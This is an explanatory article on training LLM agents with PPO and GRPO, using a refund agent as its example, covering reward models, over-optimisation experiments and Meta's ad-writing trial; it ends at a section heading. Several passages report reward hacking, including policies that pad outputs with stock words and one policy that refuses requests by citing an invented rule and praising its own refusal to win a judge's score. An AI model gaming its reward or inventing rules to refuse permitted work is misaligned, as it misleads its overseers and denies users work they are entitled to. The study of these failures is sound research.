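# Tuning LLM agents for business tasks with PPO and related reinforcement learning: when it beats prompting and when it overfits the evaluation

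## Prompting, reward training and PPO: what each one changes

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, reading the results and writing to a user. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, write advertisements and make sales. To improve its agent, a company can rewrite the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it acts. It can also train the model, which changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to what it reads.

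In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The most established such algorithm for language models is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Many teams now use a related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

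An online shop might use an LLM support agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund, or pass the conversation to a human. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. Company policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. A good agent checks the order, refunds the right amount if the customer qualifies, and tells the customer truthfully what it did.

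### What a prompt reaches and what training reaches

Given text $s$, a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The text $s$ contains the prompt, the conversation so far and any tool results. Each action is one token (a word or part of a word), so a tool call or a reply is a sequence of actions. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy, which is unrelated to company policies such as refund rules.

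Prompting changes $s$ but not $\theta$. An engineer can add an instruction (check the delivery date before any refund), an example of a well-handled case, or a better tool description (the refund tool takes the amount in pence and cannot undo a payment). These changes take effect immediately, anyone can read them, and the engineer can quickly remove them. Training changes $\theta$, which changes the probability of each action in every situation, including situations nobody anticipated.

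Suppose the agent skips the date check in one conversation out of ten despite a clear instruction. Better wording might fix that. Training directly lowers the probability of the refund call at that point and raises the probability of the date look-up. Training and prompting can also be combined, since a trained model still takes a prompt.

### Imitation first

The classic training pipeline comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

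$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, such as a customer's message with the order details, $y_i$ is the reply an experienced employee wrote, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to that reply. The loss falls as the model gives the employee's replies higher probability.

Imitation teaches format and tone well, but its loss doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. A refund of 400 pounds instead of 40 differs from the right answer by one character, and the loss penalizes it much like any other slip.

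### A reward model fitted to pairs

The second stage supplies a judgement of quality. People compare two replies to the same message, and a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns to predict which one they prefer. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss is

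$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to message $x$, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the collected pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model predicts the human choice with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, for a loss of 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the loss is 1.31.

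Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, over about 33,000 prompts. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers who had not 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 72.6%. So the reward model predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would, but it was still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. In the next stage, PPO trains the language model to score highly on this imperfect reward model.

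### PPO and the KL penalty

In the third stage the model writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The average now runs over messages $x$ and the policy's own replies $y$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. If the SFT model gave a reply a probability of 0.02 and the trained policy gives it 0.10, the log ratio is $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 0.16 from that reply's reward.

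The penalty is there because most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT's reward model were between replies from SFT models, so its scores should be trusted less as the policy moves away from such text. The penalty limits over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still brings better results.

PPO also needs to know which actions deserve the credit. It uses a value model, often called a critic, which predicts the final reward from any point in the conversation. Suppose the prediction for the lamp case stands at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after the agent looks up the order, and drops to 0.1 after it refunds the wrong amount. The look-up then earns an advantage of +0.3 and the refund −0.7. Formally the one-step difference is

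$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $V$ the value model's prediction and $\gamma$ a discount on later reward, which language-model training usually sets to 1. PPO implementations commonly blend these differences over later steps, a technique called generalised advantage estimation.

The part that gives PPO its name is a limit on each update. Let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of an action now divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO maximises

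$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over steps, and the clip function forces the ratio into the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

Suppose the probability of the refund call has risen from 0.40 to 0.52, a ratio of 1.3. If the refund was right, with an advantage of +1, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. PPO uses the smaller term, 1.2. That term is constant, so its gradient (the direction in which to nudge the weights) is zero, and this example no longer raises the probability. If the refund was a mistake, with an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and PPO uses −1.3. That term still varies with the ratio, so its gradient pushes the probability back down.

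| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | PPO uses | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | less likely |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | more likely |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push |

PPO therefore stops rewarding movement in the right direction once an update has gone far enough, but still allows it to correct any movement in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best KL penalty instead, and −0.39 with neither.

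Clipping in the pipeline above compares the policy only with its version from a few gradient steps earlier, so a hundred modest updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model over the whole run.

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT, which was trained with PPO, with prompted GPT-3. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (give or take 3 points), but 71% of the time (give or take 4) when GPT-3 had a prompt with a few worked examples. That prompt came from a small contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones. PPO training still won clearly on requests from customers absent from the training data, but a couple of hours' work on the baseline's prompt reduced its lead considerably. The judges were paid labellers rather than the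 customers who had written the requests.

### GRPO: scoring attempts against each other

PPO's value model is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, with the memory and computing bill that implies. It is also hard to train well when the only reward arrives on the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave those two reasons for dropping it and introduced GRPO. The agent makes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, and the group's average stands in for the value model's prediction:

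$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and std is their standard deviation. Let the refund agent try the lamp case eight times, and let two attempts succeed with reward 1 while six fail with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. For each token the agent wrote, GRPO puts these numbers into PPO's clipped term:

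$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio as before, for token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is an estimate of the divergence from the reference model. The full objective averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each rollout, and then averages the results over the group. GRPO charges the KL penalty here, directly in the objective, and leaves the reward untouched.

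GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the agent looks up the order correctly and then refunds the wrong amount, the correct look-up gets the same −0.58 as the error. *ProCAP* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained way to assign credit in long agent tasks, lists this as one of GRPO's two main limits.

The other limit is that a group with identical outcomes gives the model nothing to learn from. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and only the KL term can change the model. This is common when tasks are very hard or very easy for the agent. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, while at a 50% success rate fewer than one group in a hundred has identical outcomes. To avoid this, many training recipes listed in Lambert's survey, *Lecture 5*, keep only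 tasks with a pass rate of roughly 20 to 80%. The lecture also describes dropping uniform groups during training and refilling the batch.

An agent that never handles a certain kind of refund correctly will not learn it from a pass-or-fail reward. A better prompt, SFT on good examples, or partial credit has to produce the first successes. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, describes this sort of reinforcement learning as turning behaviour that works only occasionally into robust behaviour. The maths results in *DeepSeekMath* fit that description. GRPO raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on a benchmark of competition problems, but it did not improve the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. The comparison did not include a rewritten prompt. Whether reinforcement learning can also find new abilities is still an open question,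 but a company may mainly want its refund agent to be reliable.

### Where the reward comes from

One source of reward is a reward model, which suits qualities that can't be checked against a definite answer, such as whether a refusal is polite and clear. A common shortcut is to have an existing language model score outputs against a written rubric.

The reward can also come from a program's check, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. In the lamp case, a script can inspect the shop's database after the conversation to check whether the agent refunded 40 pounds on the right order and changed nothing else. The reward is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

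The remaining source of reward is users' behaviour. The shop could reward a thumbs-up, a short conversation, or a customer who does not write again within a week. These signals come from the people the agent serves, but they arrive late, are noisy, and can reflect reasons unrelated to the agent's performance.

All of these are proxies, meaning quantities the company can measure and optimise. The target is the result the company wants. Here, that means customers who qualify get their money promptly, customers who don't qualify get an honest explanation, and as few as possible have to ask twice. Each proxy differs from the target in its own way. A reward model may score long, warm replies highly whatever they contain. A database check passes an agent that refunds correctly but then gives the customer a false payment date. Customers are happy to get refunds they aren't entitled to. Researchers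 call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward through a fault like these without doing what the company wanted.

### Where the score is read

The same scoring rule can give very different evidence depending on the tasks behind it.

A rising score on training tasks shows only that the optimisation works. Lambert notes that training with verifiable rewards can go through the same few examples hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary SFT makes one or two passes.

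The agent does not train on validation tasks, but the team uses the results on them to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. After that choice, the validation score is no longer a fair estimate of how well the chosen version performs. For example, if twenty versions of the refund agent each have exactly a 70% chance of success on every task, and each is tested once on 100 validation tasks, the best score will typically be about 78%, with the extra eight points due to luck.

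Held-out tasks play no part in training or in choosing between versions, so they give a fair estimate of performance on similar tasks. That fairness also depends on how a team splits the data. Ouyang and colleagues split theirs by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. A shop that splits tickets at random can put a customer's first message about a lamp in the training set and the follow-up in the test set.

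In deployment, where the agent serves real customers, the strongest evidence is an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two versions. Nothing earlier in the list can replace it, because held-out tasks normally share the scoring rule with training, so if the agent has found a fault in that rule, the held-out score rises too. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a hosted training service, treats a wide gap between training reward and validation reward as a sign of reward hacking. Such a gap is a warning, but hacking can also occur without one, because the same grader produces both rewards and an exploit that works on every ticket would raise both.

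### What teams use in 2026

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two of its many variants, both of which keep the group score but change the clipping. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole response, and CISPO limits the weight on each token without cutting its gradient to zero. Many recipes for single-turn maths also drop the KL penalty, on the argument that a program's check is harder to over-optimise than a reward model. The penalty is returning in long agent tasks to keep training stable.

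Meanwhile, some teams have returned to PPO for long tasks. *T1* (2026), on an agent that works in a computer's command line, reports a GRPO run that scored 51.7% (46 of 89 held-out tasks) after both ten and twenty training steps. The team then switched to PPO with a full-size value model. Two checkpoints from one run are weak evidence against GRPO, but the reasoning behind the switch is sound enough. Eight long rollouts of one task take as much compute as one rollout each of eight different tasks, and a value model makes it possible to train on the eight different tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent, adds that PPO can penalise a single bad tool call without penalising the whole attempt.

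That last benefit depends on an accurate value model. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested ordinary PPO value models on text-based household tasks and a simulated web shop, and found that their accuracy at picking the better of two actions fell towards chance as tasks grew longer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), the most direct comparison of the algorithms, finds no overall winner. PPO generally led with small batches of rollouts, and GRPO caught up as batches grew, needing larger ones on longer and more complex tasks. A refund conversation is short and takes little compute to repeat in simulation, which would seem to favour GRPO, though none of these studies measured outcomes with customers.

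### What each route requires

| Route | Access to weights | What the company supplies | Attempts by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | instructions and test tasks | one or a few per test task, for each version |
| SFT | own model or hosted service | thousands of good examples | none during training |
| GRPO | own model or hosted service | tasks and a scoring rule | a group per task, on every pass |
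| PPO | own model or hosted service, plus a value model | tasks and a scoring rule | one or more per task, on every pass |

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into rollouts, the outputs a model generates during training. Lambert reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented model, needed 5 to 14 times more computing for generating text than for updating weights. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and about 144,000 questions, so a single pass would take about 9.2 million outputs. A shop that trains an agent on 500 refund scenarios, with eight attempts at each, needs 4,000 conversations per pass. The agent can't practise with real customers' money, so the shop also has to build a copy of its order system and a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer.

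PPO with a reward model needs memory for four networks: the policy, its frozen reference copy, the value model and the reward model. GRPO needs only the policy if a program checks the outputs and there is no KL penalty. The RLHF Book puts the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, but tuning a small agent for one business task takes far less compute.

A company without its own hardware can pay to train a model on Microsoft's service. It uploads training and validation tasks and supplies a grader, which may compare text, run code or use another model to assign a score. Microsoft does not name the algorithm in its guide. A job pauses automatically when its cost reaches $5,000. In mid-2026 the service offered two models for this kind of training, o4-mini and, by invitation only, GPT-5. Both date from 2025, so a company that trains one should compare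 the result with a newer model given a carefully written prompt.

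## How optimising a reward model goes too far: a controlled experiment

PPO trained InstructGPT to score well on an imperfect reward model. To find out how long such training helps before the replies get worse, a team would have to collect a very large number of human judgements of the policy's outputs as training continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a model.

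### The set-up

The researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies to everyday instructions, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time. They also scored the same replies with the gold model so that they could track both scores, but they did not use the gold scores in the optimisation.

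They optimised either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. The baseline was the SFT model before any optimisation, with its average score set to zero. The experiment did not compare either method with a better prompt.

One riddle from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. With 30,000 replies to this riddle, for example, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

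### Two curves and a worked example

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

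This example uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ in the reinforcement-learning formula, which are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\ln d$, which is zero when $\ln d = a/b - 1 = 1$. So the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4. It falls back to zero when $\ln d = a/b = 2$, at $d \approx 7.39$ and a KL divergence of about 54.6. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$, and the last column below assumes exact proportion.

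| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score | Proxy score, as a multiple of its value at the gold peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 4.00 | 16.0 | 1.23 | 1.47 |
| 5.50 | 30.3 | 0.81 | 2.02 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 | 2.72 |
| 9.00 | 81.0 | −0.89 | 3.31 |

A team that watched only the proxy score would see steady progress down the table, but by the fifth row the policy is no better than the model it started from, and by the sixth it is worse. The team doesn't have to hit the best stopping point exactly, though, because in this example the gold score stays within 10% of its peak from a KL divergence of about 2.6 up to 16.

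KL values aren't comparable between methods. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of only 5.9 even at n = 1,000. PPO builds each update on the last and reaches a much higher KL for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

Some training methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to several such methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

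### What moves the peak

A larger proxy delays the decline. In the PPO runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the worked example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size.

With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold, though $a$ and $b$ changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Four passes over the same comparisons gained nothing over one pass, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

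Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Under this law, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 gains as much as going from 10,000 to about 140,000. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and returns diminish quickly under either law. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled replies, but did not train a policy.

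Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

### Why the gold score falls

Part of the gap is ordinary selection of lucky errors. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Among replies with a proxy score $x$ above average, the expected gold score is above average by

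$$x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, a reply with a proxy score 3 points above average is expected to have a gold score about 2 points above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher proxy score still always means a higher expected gold score, so this kind of noise cannot explain a decline in the gold score.

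Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer replies were usually better in the comparisons it learned from. The proxy learns to favour length, so the policy learns to write longer replies. Eventually the replies are longer than any in the data, and extra length no longer improves them, but the proxy still scores them higher. Training keeps making the replies that the proxy overrates more likely, so the policy moves towards replies that the proxy scores least reliably.

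In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO on two tasks, counselling replies and short stories, each against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the short-story run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is fine, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that most of them start that way.

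The policy has to produce an output that exploits an error before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether measurements taken before GRPO training predict which errors in a judge (a language model that scores outputs) the policy will exploit. In one run, against a judge included as a positive control, the policy produced only five responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never became established. A flaw in a reward can therefore be harmless throughout one training run but matter in the next, if a different starting model or prompt makes the outputs that exploit it more common.

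### Why held-out tasks don't reveal it

An agent overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it does well on the tasks it trained on and worse on new ones. A refund agent might learn the right answers to 500 practice tickets without learning the refund rules. Testing it on held-out tickets would expose this, because its score would drop.

Over-optimisation need not cause such a drop, because the same proxy scores the held-out tickets. Lambert calls it a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against judges that scored replies from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. On held-out prompts, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while a stronger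 gold judge's scores for the same replies fell.

Both problems come from optimising a proxy. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as the special case in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. The two still need different remedies. More practice tickets reduce overfitting but do little to correct a reward model that overrates apologies.

### Stopping in time

The most obvious remedy is to stop training near the peak. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. With GRPO, Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not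 prevent the decline.

Deciding when to stop training requires some knowledge of the gold curve. A company doesn't have that curve, but it can estimate a few points on it by having people compare replies from successive checkpoints with replies from the starting model. Because the curve is flat near the top, a handful of checkpoints may be enough. An automatic detector is cheaper. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical sign of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting model beat models trained to the end on the same standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

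The analysis by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the limit on KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 2.3. That figure comes from their idealised selection problem, and PPO needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a team should raise the limit slowly but not rely on the exact figure.

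### Several reward models, or a second one as a check

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed ensembles on this basis. How much they help depends on how far the errors overlap. For $J$ reward models whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

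$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. When picking the best of up to 32 answers to school maths problems, five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). This gain was small, the generator was weak (it solved 3% of the problems), and the main test did not involve training.

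They also prove that disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident replies by the same amount, the error does not make their scores differ, so finding it takes evidence from outside the ensemble.

That is why it helps to have a second reward model, trained on other data, that never supplies the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check when training against written rubrics. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score replies to unfamiliar prompts. The stronger judge may be biased too, but a constant bias shifts all its scores equally, so it cannot make them fall over time while the training judge's scores rise.

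So a fall in the second score is a good reason to stop, but a rise is weaker evidence that the policy is still improving. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the training judges reasoned before scoring, and the policies' scores from the gold judge kept rising. The researchers read 100 outputs of one such policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It consistently refused the request, cited an invented rule that banned exactly that request, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated these outputs highly even after the team rewrote its instructions to catch the trick. On a public creative-writing benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. The two judges came from the same company and shared the weakness, despite having different instructions and scoring methods. On open-ended prompts, Afrin and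 Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges from different families were negatively correlated (−0.21), so a team would have to guess which judge to trust.

### Fresh labels

A reward model fails on outputs unlike its training data, so a natural response is to label the new outputs and train it again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a team covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each:

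$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

In the worked example, optimising against one reward model gives no gain at $d = 7.39$, while three rounds would give a gain of 4.06. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF, using PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model to supply the labels. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero. After four rounds, the gold score stayed above zero at the same divergence. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The best recipe was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the SFT model. Policies that continued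 from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from earlier damage. Combining the reward models from successive rounds in an ensemble added little when the models were small, but came close to the best recipe when they were about twice the size.

Baldo and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They added about 15,000 pairs to the 30,000 used to train their counselling reward model, to teach it to penalise the policy's bad habits. Quality still rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different bad habits. But the team built the new pairs from a list of known faults and the old reward model's scores, without new human judgements, so this tested patching known errors rather than adding fresh labels. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs (78.5% and 78.6%), and neither figure indicated that quality would fall during training.

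Updating the reward during the run did help compared with training on the reward model alone, using external benchmarks as a proxy for quality. Every five steps, a large language model read a sample of outputs and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. A smaller model then applied those penalties to every later output.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
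|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the decline much smaller, but did not eliminate it. They can only counter a habit after it appears in the outputs.

### What a gold model and a single reply leave out

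The 2022 experiment measured the gap between a proxy reward model and a gold reward model. Gao and colleagues say the main thing this set-up cannot capture is the mistakes of real labellers, who may prefer a reply that looks helpful to one that is. Their gold labels also contained no random noise, and both models were versions of GPT-3, so the two may have shared errors that neither curve would show. They expected that policies as weak as theirs would not deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could. The invented rules in the work of Liu and colleagues look like an early case of such manipulation, and there even the gold curve was misleading.

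The task was also a single reply. A refund agent takes many steps, and an early mistake changes everything that follows. Baldo and colleagues came a little closer to this by studying conversations of up to four replies to a simulated patient. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Nobody has fitted $a$ and $b$ for an agent that calls tools, and a company can't use the peak in the worked example, or any in the 2022 paper, to decide how long to train one.

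### Do programmatic checks escape the problem?

A script that compares the refund in the shop's database with the correct amount isn't trained on examples, so it has no training data for the policy to drift away from. It is as accurate on strange conversations as on ordinary ones. This helps explain why, as Baldo and colleagues note, teams can train for much longer on verifiable rewards than on preference models.

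*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares rewards from language-model judges with rewards from a program's check, using the same GRPO recipe. Training against the judges produced no detectable improvement in accuracy on held-out questions. Training against the program's check improved the 1.5-billion-parameter policy but not the 0.5-billion-parameter one. This evidence is modest because each policy had only two runs of 150 steps with the check. The program also misjudged 5.7% of the answers in a sample that the researchers inspected.

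A comment in the LessWrong thread *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* distinguishes three gaps that may not show in a score: between training and test conditions, between the labels and the reward model, and between what people want and what the labels record. A programmatic check removes the second gap because it doesn't use a reward model. The agent can still fail on unfamiliar tickets, and the check can omit something customers care about, such as a correct payment date. The shop can train against its database for much longer than against a reward model, but it still needs people to read what the agent tells customers.

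## Meta's ad-writing model: PPO tested on 35,000 advertisers

In early 2024, Meta gave thousands of Facebook advertisers AdLlama, an ad-writing model trained with PPO, and measured how often people clicked on their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and the trial. The trial is the clearest field test so far of PPO with a reward model on a business metric.

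AdLlama reads one ad and writes a new version in a single step, without using tools or talking to customers, so training doesn't involve working out which of several steps earned the reward. The trial is therefore good evidence about tuning a model to write text that improves a metric, but much weaker evidence about tuning something like the refund agent.

### The product and the earlier model

Businesses set up Facebook ads in Ads Manager, which includes a feature called Text Generation. An advertiser types in a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop at the weekend, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five texts for one ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

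The feature launched in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model that Meta had trained by SFT. Meta produced the training examples by prompting the 70-billion-parameter version to rewrite existing ads, with instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". For a later SFT model, Meta added rewrites by human contractors. The large model's rewrites tended to be more creative but contained more invented claims, while the contractors' were often better but less varied. Jiang and colleagues used this later SFT model as the control in their trial and tried to improve on it with PPO.

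### Seven million pairs of ads

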